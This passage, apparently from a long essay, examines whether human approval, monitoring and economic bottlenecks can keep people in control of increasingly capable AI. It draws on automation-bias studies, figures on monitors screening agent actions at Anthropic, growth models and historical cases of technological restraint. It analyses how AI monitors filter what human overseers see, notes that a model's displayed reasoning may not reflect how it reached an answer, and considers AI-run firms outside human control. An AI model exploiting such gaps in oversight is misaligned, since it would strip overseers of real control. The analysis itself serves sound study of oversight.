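*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* is more sceptical and treats the agents' poor performance on such research as an unsolved bottleneck. This is compatible with the TasteVal result, because the problems in TasteVal were fixed and mostly had clear scores. For now, AI seems better at finding ways to reach a goal than at deciding which goals are worth pursuing, though the evidence doesn't show that this difference will last.

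### What people do when a machine recommends something

People can have the right to select without using it. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation instead of checking for oneself. The clearest way to measure it is to give people some recommendations that the experimenter knows are wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct answer about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Experience gave some protection, but even the most experienced group fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong.

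Training people to use AI may not solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and the rest received advice without them. After statistical adjustment, the doctors given the faulty advice scored 14 percentage points lower.

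Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 participants, who answered reasoning questions and could consult an AI. In the first experiment, accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points compared with unaided participants when the AI was right, and fell by about 15 when it was wrong. At these rates, relying on the AI would improve accuracy overall as long as it was right more than about three times in eight.

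Evidence from ordinary use is less controlled. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to a source. Many of those people may have wanted only a rough answer, so the finding is weak evidence of how they would behave if an error could hurt someone.

Coding agents offer a closer parallel to approving an AI's work, because many of them need the user's permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of permission requests. Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let the agent proceed without permission requests in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent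 more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

The 93% figure does not show how many users still read the requests. The rise in interruptions suggests that some experienced users had switched to watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong. This may be a better use of their attention than approving every command, as long as they notice problems before the agent does something they can't undo.

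At a large company, people can look at only a tiny part of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish figures on this and on the share of research that AI performs. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), says that, by Anthropic's own count, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. None of the measured work was fully autonomous.

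An automatic monitor checked more than a billion decisions by Anthropic's agents that month and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags about 100,000 records of completed work each week for further checks and sends the 50 or so most urgent to people. Software therefore chooses the roughly one in 2,000 flagged records that human reviewers see. This may be the only practical way to supervise so much work, but it gives the monitoring system agenda control over the people who are supposed to be in charge.

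### When human choice makes the result worse

Besides following a machine when it is wrong, people can overrule it when it is right, a mistake that becomes more harmful as the machine improves.

The best-known evidence is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published by mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI at a task, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, and results were better in tasks that involved creating content.

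These experiments used AI systems that are now old, and Hill (2026) notes in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* that an average across tasks cannot predict how a particular team will perform. Still, the pattern is a problem for anyone who wants people to keep the final choice over a superintelligence's work, since the AI would be better at nearly every task.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 doctors worked on difficult cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it. Access to the model barely helped the doctors, perhaps because they did not ask it the right questions or did not believe its answers.

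Overruling an AI can do more harm than good. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong. A doctor overrules it on 100 of them, correcting an error in 20 cases and introducing one in the other 80. Errors rise from 50 to 110, so accuracy falls from 95% to 89%. Overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them correct the AI's mistakes. If a better AI makes only 10 errors, a doctor who corrects all of them still lowers accuracy if they introduce more than 10 new ones.

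Philosophers have concluded from such cases that a reliable AI's answer should replace a person's own reasons, a view that *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) discusses. If the AI is right more often than the person, mixing in the person's judgement is likely to lower accuracy.

Lange rejects this view for several reasons. An AI may not have considered everything the person knows, but its good record can lead people to assume it has. It also gives few of the signs, such as hesitation, that people use to recognise when an expert is beyond their competence. And a doctor who stops using their own medical reasoning may have no way to judge an unexplained diagnosis.

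Lange proposes that people follow a reliable AI by default but reconsider when the question lies outside the area in which people have tested the AI, when there are signs that it is biased or keeps making the same error, when a comparably reliable adviser disagrees with it, or when they have evidence that it probably did not take into account. In the example of the scans, a doctor who overruled the AI only in these situations would probably intervene less often and be right more often when they did.

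An AI's accuracy helps with questions that have a correct answer, but it does not settle which goal to pursue. Suppose an AI recommends surgery for throat cancer because 80% of patients survive five years, compared with 70% after radiotherapy, but the patient would lose their voice. A patient who chooses radiotherapy to keep their voice has not made a mistake, but a study that measured only survival would count the choice as one. Some of the measured loss from letting people choose may therefore come from scoring them by a goal they do not share.

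This reply defends the patient who chooses radiotherapy, but not a doctor who misreads the scan. People may also excuse an error by calling it a difference in values. A hospital could guard against this by asking patients what matters to them before showing them the recommendation.

Having people choose the goals should therefore reduce accuracy only a little, while having them redo an AI's technical judgements could reduce it a lot. In the research systems described earlier, this is a reason for scientists to set Co-Scientist's objective rather than second-guess its chemistry. But technical decisions can also depend on goals, as when an AI trades a drug's strength against its side effects, and a person who stays out of the details may not notice.

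### When approval means something

Zheng and colleagues require that a person have access to evidence and the power to overrule for their approval to have a real effect on the outcome. The findings above suggest that the approver also needs time and competence.

Important details can be lost before they reach the person who decides, a problem Hill calls "qualification attrition". Hill describes how an analyst can write a careful assessment, an AI can summarise it accurately, and a manager can turn the summary into a briefing, yet the executive who approves the plan never learns what it depends on. With KIRA6, for example, "most active against one of four cell lines" could become "active against leukaemia cells" and then "a promising leukaemia drug". A longer report may not help, because it can bury the crucial condition that a good summary would have kept.

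Something like this happened with A-Lab, an automated laboratory whose developers reported in 2023 that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted. Zheng and colleagues recount that other scientists questioned what the products were and whether they were new. According to a later correction, the compounds were new to the system's prediction platform, but not necessarily to science. Manual reanalysis for the correction confirmed 36 of the 40 remaining syntheses and was inconclusive on the other four. Someone deciding whether to fund more such work would have wanted to know that from the beginning.

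An AI's account of its own reasoning is a poor substitute for evidence. Lack and colleagues cite research in which an apparent explanation raised people's trust even when its content was random. They also note that the reasoning a model displays may not match the process that produced its answer. The approver needs something they can check, such as the original measurements or an independent repeat of the experiment.

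**Time.** In October 2026, the average OpenAI researcher had agents doing 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, according to The Rundown AI. A researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day supervising would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of agent work. That could be plenty for monitoring a training run, but it is very little for deciding whether a surprising result is real. People could keep more time for important decisions by letting agents make routine ones without asking.

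An approver needs to be able to spot the kinds of error that matter, but doesn't need to match the AI's ability. The experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's study knew to ask whether an improvement was larger than the normal variation between runs. Someone without that knowledge might approve a result that was only luck. An organisation can test its approvers by occasionally including a proposal with a known flaw and recording how many of them reject it. The rejection rate would be much more informative than a long record of agreement, provided the planted flaws resemble the AI's real errors.

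A person at a checkpoint may hesitate to say no if it would lose the company months of work or damage their own career. Zheng and colleagues warn that such a person may still get the blame for results they couldn't control. To make the right to refuse usable, the organisation has to decide in advance what happens after a refusal and make that outcome tolerable.

In practice, people at AI companies can sometimes refuse to proceed. After security incidents in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August, it further restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but the amount used for other models rose by 17%, offsetting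 about 85% of the fall.

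## The argument that economic bottlenecks keep people in the decision

OpenAI slowed its work on Astra because people there decided to. New technologies also face delays that nobody chooses, because someone has to test them, pay for them, build factories and find customers. Some writers expect these delays to keep people involved no matter how capable AI becomes.

Suppose a new battery takes ten years to reach people's homes, two of them spent on discovery. If AI makes discovery 100 times faster, discovery takes about a week, but the whole project still takes 8.02 years. An AI that made the discovery instantly would save only about another week.

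The argument for human control depends on the claims that slow stages will set the pace of technology and that people will steer technology because they work in those stages. A good deal of evidence supports the first claim, but it doesn't establish the second.

### "A Surge, not a Singularity"

The philosopher Max More made an early version of the argument in 1998, when he predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity" in the discussion of Vinge's essay that Hanson organised. More had no doubt that AI would reach human level at some point, though he thought the step from there to superintelligence might take years, decades or even centuries. He mainly argued that a superintelligence would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. To change the world drastically, it would also need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines. Because large, slower organisations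 would still dominate the economy, it would mostly have to work at their pace.

More's evidence was that businesses had used computers for decades before clear productivity gains appeared, because they first had to reorganise their work. He also accepted that physical change could come much faster if advanced nanotechnology and robotics arrived before superintelligence did. So his argument depends partly on the state of manufacturing, which AI could change.

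The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford replied to Vinge that "a simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular. Such a term acts like friction. A quantity that starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its square becomes infinite after one unit of time. If the rate is instead its square minus a hundredth of its cube, the quantity levels off at 100. Benford had in mind breakdowns, power failures and the anger of people left behind, and he thought that anyone who wanted physical power would have to deal with the rest of humanity. But he also expected most people to take no part in the change and barely notice it, so in his version friction limits the superintelligence without giving most people a say in what it does.

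Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the mailing-list discussion, suggested that laboratories might start to produce ideas much faster than society could absorb them. Hanson answered that the economy had always had more ideas than anyone could implement, and that the rate at which people could absorb change had long been a limit. This is probably the best starting point for an argument about control, because somebody has to choose among the ideas when there are too many to implement.

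Vinge expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one, which he thought would be much safer. He doubted that existing investments would slow it down, because he predicted that new infrastructure would be so much better and so easy to install that people would have to adopt it even where they had spent heavily on the old kind. He also warned that anyone who expects poor economic returns to limit progress should ask "who (or what) is getting the economic return". If companies run by AI earn the money and reinvest it, More's superintelligence no longer has to persuade a human investor to fund it.

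### What intelligence depends on

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the argument a more detailed form in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He asked about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence helps when other things are scarce. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Amodei listed five factors that could limit a very intelligent AI in the same way:

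- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can now.
- **Human constraints.** These include laws, habits and the behaviour of governments.
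- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei thought that these limits would heavily constrain intelligence at first, but that AI would find ways around most of them. It might develop a laboratory method that replaces animal experiments, or help build a better particle accelerator. He also argued that major discoveries in biology often came later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He guessed that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could happen at least ten times as often.

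Four of the five factors would slow an AI down even if there were no people. They may limit the speed of technology, but they can't by themselves give anyone control of it. The fifth factor is human constraints. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fears reduced the impact of nuclear power and supersonic flight, among other technologies. He counts this as lost progress, but it is also evidence that people changed which technologies they lived with, whether or not they chose well.

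Amodei's later essays treat slow institutions as a problem. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another of his kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about that summer, and that companies must slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He evidently did not expect existing bottlenecks to slow AI development enough. This is consistent with his 2024 list, since improving software with AI involves less waiting for cells and animals than developing drugs does.

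The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more confident that change will be slow. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and spreading those products through the economy. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and they think much of people's work will become controlling AI systems.

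They also doubt that AI will far surpass trained people at tasks such as forecasting political events, so they partly reject the idea of superintelligence. Later in 2025 they published an essay with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario describes AI taking over its own development. Both groups agreed that a strong form of general AI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. Their case for lasting human control therefore applies mainly to weaker systems.

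### Weak links

Economists have a formal model of bottlenecks. They often call it the O-ring theory, after the rubber seals that failed and destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a version in which every task is essential. With two tasks and equal weights, output is

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task done. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of the other. In a weak-link model, σ is below 1. If σ is 1/2, the formula simplifies to Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂).

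If the two tasks are designing batteries and building them, and each starts at a speed of 1, output is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. If AI raises design speed to 100, output rises to 0.99. As design speed grows without limit, output approaches 1, so speeding up one task can at most double output. By the same rule, eliminating two years of the ten-year battery project makes it 10/8, or 1.25, times as fast.

More generally, suppose AI can do unlimited amounts of the tasks that now account for a share s of costs. Output then rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). The table shows the result for several cases.

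| Tasks that AI performs without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work (one third) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of all tasks | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% of all tasks | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3. At that value, unlimited cognitive work would make the economy only about a fifth larger. At 0.75, the economy would more than triple, and as σ approaches 1, the gain grows without limit. So the model's reassuring results depend heavily on the value of σ. Jones and Tonetti also used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in the past, a step they call "heroic".

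Past US growth gives the model some support. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises an article by Charles Jones, one of the two economists. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet US income per person still grows at roughly 2% a year, as it has for 150 years. Electricity, antibiotics and the internet did not change that long-run rate either.

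Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. If machines keep improving at the rate typical of private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, once machines take over the last essential tasks, unless some of those tasks always need people.

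In the slower simulation, growth is almost identical for 75 years whether or not the economy will always need human labour. People could therefore watch growth figures for most of a lifetime without learning whether their place in the economy was permanent.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement over AI and growth to beliefs about weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario it discusses from the same research. Its forecast is higher because it predicts that automation will happen sooner. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites another model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

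AI research may have bottlenecks of its own. In the model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), AI quickly gets better at the research tasks it can do, but the share of tasks that only people can do may shrink too slowly. If it does, those tasks make up a growing share of the real cost of research, and progress slows as people become the limiting factor.

### Adoption and repair in 2026

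Figures from 2026 show a clear gap between what AI can do and how much organisations use it. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau survey figures that put the share of US businesses using AI at a quarter, and at more than 60% among computing and publishing firms. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of surveyed companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had stopped rising.

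This is roughly what More, Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted, but it covers only firms that use AI themselves. A household that has never used a chatbot can still install a battery that an AI designed. AI could therefore shape many of the products people buy before most businesses have reorganised their work around it. A more capable AI might also require less reorganisation, because it could adapt to how a firm already works.

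In software security, AI has sped up the search for flaws, while people remain involved in fixing them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its AI has found in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the people who maintain the software. By that count, about 4% have been fixed, though the ledger may lag behind the repairs.

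The maintainers decide what goes into their own code, so in that sense the bottleneck leaves them in charge. But they did not choose to receive thousands of reports, and an attacker who finds one of the reported flaws doesn't have to wait for them. In the abstract of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones warns that weak links can slow the benefits of AI while speeding up its risks, because damage to one link can break a chain. A queue of unrepaired flaws fits this description well, since the software remains open to attack while the repairs are delayed.

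### When a delay gives people control

Jones also comes close to connecting weak links with control. He writes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. This is true of much research today. However, choosing a hypothesis is itself a task, and TasteVal found that AI can already choose experiments more efficiently than experts when someone has set the goal. If AI also takes over choosing hypotheses, research may still have to wait for laboratory work, but nobody in the laboratory will be deciding which hypothesis to test.

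A bottleneck lets people steer technology only if someone there can compare alternatives, refuse them and redirect the work. Building a sodium battery factory might hold up a project for three years, but the builders can't switch the factory to a different battery. A permit office can reject a design, but if it sees only one, it faces the same take-it-or-leave-it choice as Romer and Rosenthal's voters. A buyer choosing between two good batteries can reject one in a minute, and that choice may do more to steer battery design than three years of construction.

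Scarcity does raise people's pay. In slides for a talk also called *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that weak links earn high returns and gives radiologists as an example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training them, but there are now more radiologists and they earn more, because their job includes much besides reading scans. High pay gives workers some bargaining power, which they could use to demand a say. Unless they do, an electrician who earns triple for wiring up AI-designed batteries has no more influence over the batteries' design than before.

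Delay can still be valuable because it gives people time to learn. Suppose ten million homes are due to get the battery whose cells begin to swell in their sixth summer. If installers fit a million a year, about six million homes have the battery when the fault appears, and the other four million can have something else. If robots fit all ten million in the first year, every home has the battery by then. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly warns that if AI compresses decades of change into a few years, society will have to make major decisions without time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. But delay helps the four million homes only if someone notices the swelling and has the power to stop the installers.

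Some people in the AI industry now want deliberate delays. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. In *AI* (2026), a newsletter post about the essay, Parekh reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

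Such a waiting period differs from the time cells take to grow because people chose it to check something. It would help them control the technology if testers could find a serious problem within the period and someone then had the authority to keep the model out of use. Otherwise, it would only delay the model's work by two weeks.

### A hundred proposals and time for ten

Hanson remarks that there have always been more ideas than capacity to absorb them, which suggests that people will at least keep choosing among them. Whether they do depends on how they handle the excess ideas.

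An energy ministry might have an AI that submits 100 battery designs a year. Its staff need 20 working days to examine a design properly and have 200 days a year, so they can examine ten. If they took the designs in order of arrival, the queue would grow by 90 a year. After five years it would hold 450 designs, and a new one would have to wait 45 years. Any ministry would instead look for a quick way to decide which ten designs deserve attention.

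The obvious way is to have the AI summarise the designs. If each summary takes an hour to read, all 100 take 12.5 eight-hour working days, which leaves enough time to examine nine designs properly. Giving up one examination for an overview of all 100 designs is a sensible trade, but the AI's summaries then determine which 91 designs nobody examines.

When the AI gets faster, the staff rely on it even more. At 1,000 designs a year, reading the summaries takes 125 days and leaves time for only three full examinations. At 1,600, the staff spend the whole year reading summaries and examine nothing. Every battery still has to wait for their approval, but they know only what the AI has told them. They could ask the AI to submit just ten designs, but then it would reject the rest before the staff saw them.

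*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the bottleneck to growth is the cost of human verification, not the cost of automation. If so, the scarce resource is the verification that would make human approval meaningful. This scarcity makes an hour of an examiner's attention more valuable, but it also gives everyone a reason to use less of it.

The ministry could partly protect itself by examining a few randomly chosen designs that looked unpromising in their summaries. If a tenth of those summaries were seriously misleading, two random examinations a year would have a 19% chance of exposing at least one in the first year and a 65% chance within five years. These examinations would take up a fifth of the ministry's original capacity. The ministry could also write down what it wants before the designs arrive, so that the AI sorts them by the ministry's priorities. Both measures would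 let the staff influence which designs reach the front of the queue, though they wouldn't shorten it.

### Which bottlenecks AI could remove

A bottleneck keeps people involved only as long as AI cannot remove it. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses the economist Pascual Restrepo's definition, in which a task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that task, or the value of doing a little more of it, also grows without limit. The paper then assumes that some physical tasks are bottlenecks. If computing power is unlimited, people keep a role in production as long as at least one essential physical task is infinitely costly to automate. Whether any such task exists depends on what robots can do, which can't be determined from the model.

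Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep doing some work for several decades, including calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten and negotiating a delicate business deal. Of these workers, only the negotiator has much influence over which technologies other people get.

Laboratory work looks like a weaker safeguard, since AI systems already run some experiments through robots. Tests can also get faster if AI finds better methods, although harms that take twenty years to appear will remain hard to rule out in a one-year test. Construction depends on machines and materials, and AI could improve both. The next table breaks down the ten-year battery project, using illustrative figures, to show what might happen.

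| Stage | Today | AI speeds up discovery | AI also speeds up testing and building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 2 years | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Testing | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Building the factory | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Public consultation and permits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Winning customers | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 8.02 | 4.02 |

Consultation and customers take up 30% of the project today and 75% in the last column. People would seem to matter much more, although they make the same decisions as before.

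Unlike the other stages, such as charging a cell ten thousand times, these two inherently depend on what people want. An AI might predict perfectly that a town would consent to a battery factory, but the town has not consented until its people say so. Likewise, a company can't sell batteries to households that refuse to buy them.

People's decisions to consent or buy don't have to be slow. A household can consent by ticking a box without reading the terms, and an AI could write the advertisement that persuades it to. Human demand limits producers only while people do most of the buying, and that could change if AI-run companies came to trade mainly with one another.

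The pressure to shorten these stages will grow as the others get faster. Removing the year of consultation would save 10% of the total time today and about 25% in the last column. In a race with another country, that year could decide who finishes first. A government could stop asking for the town's consent, even though robots can't give it on the town's behalf.

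## Whether societies can refuse or redirect a technology

If a government asks a town for consent, the town may refuse, and whole countries have sometimes refused a technology. How well societies could refuse or redirect technologies before AI could supply inventions is the baseline for judging what a superintelligence would change. If people never had much control over technology, they have little control to lose.

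### Is the path already fixed?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith, 1994) traces the modern debate to Karl Marx's remark that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam mill gives you the industrial capitalist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which technology dictates social change, from a weaker one, in which society also influences technology but technical momentum matters more.

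In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their aims to suit the means they already have. A city built around cars may start to judge its streets by how fast traffic moves. Its residents would seem to control the technology because they get what they want, but the cars helped to determine what they want.

The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs, defend a strong form of determinism. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever people choose. They compare civilisation to a stream that barriers can delay but can't stop from reaching the valley floor.

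Their main evidence is simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Societies isolated from each other also developed similar technologies and institutions. The Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, street grids and currency when they met.

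These cases show that individual inventors are replaceable. If Hall had given up, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. But Hall and Héroult wanted the same thing, and both lived in societies that would pay for it. To learn whether people steer technology, we would have to compare societies that wanted different things. Two energy ministries that both ask for the cheapest battery may well get the same one, but we can't infer from this what a ministry would get if it asked for a battery that can't burn.

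In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies to Mechanize with cases where societies did not converge on the same technologies. The peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but did not use carts. Historians often explain this by the lack of animals to pull them, but Drago points out that people could have pushed wheelbarrows. He also objects that no evidence could count against the Mechanize view, because its supporters can describe any missing technology as either delayed or unimportant.

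*No True Scotland* finds a similar circularity in the historical comparison. If only societies with monumental buildings, roads and armies count as civilisations, then all civilisations will have them. The essay mentions Cahokia, which became a complex and dominant society without writing. It also quotes the economic historian Robert Heilbroner, who thought that capitalism makes the path of technology more predictable than it was in ancient China or Rome. If Heilbroner was right, the absence of carts in pre-Columbian Mexico is weak evidence about which technologies modern companies could leave unbuilt.

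Both sides also cite AI as an example. Barnett and colleagues note that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020 and that OpenAI trained it just two years later. Drago answers that the industry reached GPT-4 early because of decisions that did not maximise profit, such as Google publishing the research behind modern language models and donors funding OpenAI as a non-profit without expecting a return. The two accounts are compatible if computing power set the earliest possible date and people's choices determined how soon afterwards the model appeared.

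The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in 2015 that technological determinists and their critics can each be right at a different scale. Someone who studies one product will see committees, customers and protesters change it. Over centuries, military and economic competition limits which choices survive. People might therefore have a lot of influence over the design of a battery but very little over whether their country uses batteries.

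The historian Alex Roland, whose work Jedlička discusses, compares technology to an open door that people can decide whether to walk through. Jedlička adds that someone first has to open the door by inventing the technology, and that those who want to use it may hire others to invent it. A superintelligence would take over the inventing and might produce thousands of technologies a year. People would then decide only whether to use them, unless they also told the AI which ones to try to invent.

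### Too early to know, too late to change

It is hard to time a decision to refuse or redirect a technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people see the need, they have built factories, jobs and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is now known as the Collingridge dilemma.

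When companies began selling CFCs as refrigerants, switching to another gas would have cost little. By the time chemists recognised that CFCs damage the ozone layer, people also depended on them for air conditioning, spray cans and foam.

Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies they could correct easily and to keep alternatives available, because he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. The energy ministry could follow this advice by fitting the sodium cell in a tenth of homes first and keeping one older battery factory open. It would then learn about the swelling while it still had a good fallback.

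Superintelligence could ease the dilemma by predicting harms earlier, or worsen it by speeding up adoption. Suppose a new insulating foam takes 20 years to spread through a country's buildings. If its harm becomes visible after 8 years and passing a law takes another 5, the law comes in year 13, when many buildings still don't have the foam. If robots install the foam everywhere in 2 years, the same law comes 11 years after the last building is done. Even if an AI predicted the harm on the first day, the law would still come 3 years after installation finished.

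In the Forethought paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider a century of technological progress arriving within a decade. A parliament that used to pass two major technology laws a year would have to pass twenty to keep up. AI could help legislators draft and examine them, but MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that some decisions will come before that help is available. They therefore want institutions to prepare in advance.

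AI has moved quickly from one side of the dilemma towards the other. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that models could hardly program four years earlier and now write most of the code at the major AI companies. A legislature that waited those four years for better evidence would have found the industry already dependent on the technology.

### Three cases of restraint and one failure

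Despite the dilemma, countries got rid of most CFCs. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. The protocol now covers every country and has ended about 99% of production of the chemicals it controls. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one CFC were rising again. They traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

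Human reproductive cloning is an example of a technology refused before it was used. Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, after 277 attempts. Many countries then banned cloning people, and the United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration against it in 2005. The United States never passed a federal ban. Chinese researchers cloned monkeys by a similar method in 2018, but nobody has produced a confirmed human clone.

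Restraint was less successful with heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants could inherit. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison. The condemnation and prison sentence probably deterred others, but nobody had stopped the experiment, and a third child was born from it. By 2025 American start-ups were raising money to research embryo editing.

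In the early 1990s the American government tried to restrict strong encryption, but Barnett and colleagues note that the effort collapsed within five years. The government treated encryption as a weapon for export purposes and promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have let officials decode messages. But the programmer Phil Zimmermann had released a free encryption program, PGP, in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Supporters also printed its code as a book, which the export rules did not cover, and people in Europe scanned the pages.

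| | Who could make it | Whether outsiders could detect it | What people could use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | A limited number of chemical companies | Yes, from sales and air samples | Other gases, usually at modest cost |
| Human cloning | A few specialised laboratories | Partly, since a birth is visible but the method may not be | Other fertility treatments |
| Heritable gene editing | Many laboratories with fertility expertise | Poorly, since He worked in secret | Embryo screening, for most couples |
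| Strong encryption | Anyone with a computer and the code | Hardly at all, because copying was private | Weaker encryption, or encryption officials could decode |

Refusal worked best when there were few producers, when others could see violations and when people had a cheap substitute. Four cases are too few to show which condition matters most, but Barnett and colleagues would say it is the substitute, because countries could easily restrict nuclear power while they still had coal, oil and gas. They also argue that any competitive advantage from cloning would take many decades to appear, so one generation of restraint is weak evidence that societies can refuse it.

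For them, the real test is a technology with large, immediate advantages that nothing else provides, such as nuclear weapons. Nine countries have these weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there could be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. Governments failed to prevent the weapon but did a good deal to limit its spread, helped by its materials being hard to make and fairly easy to detect.

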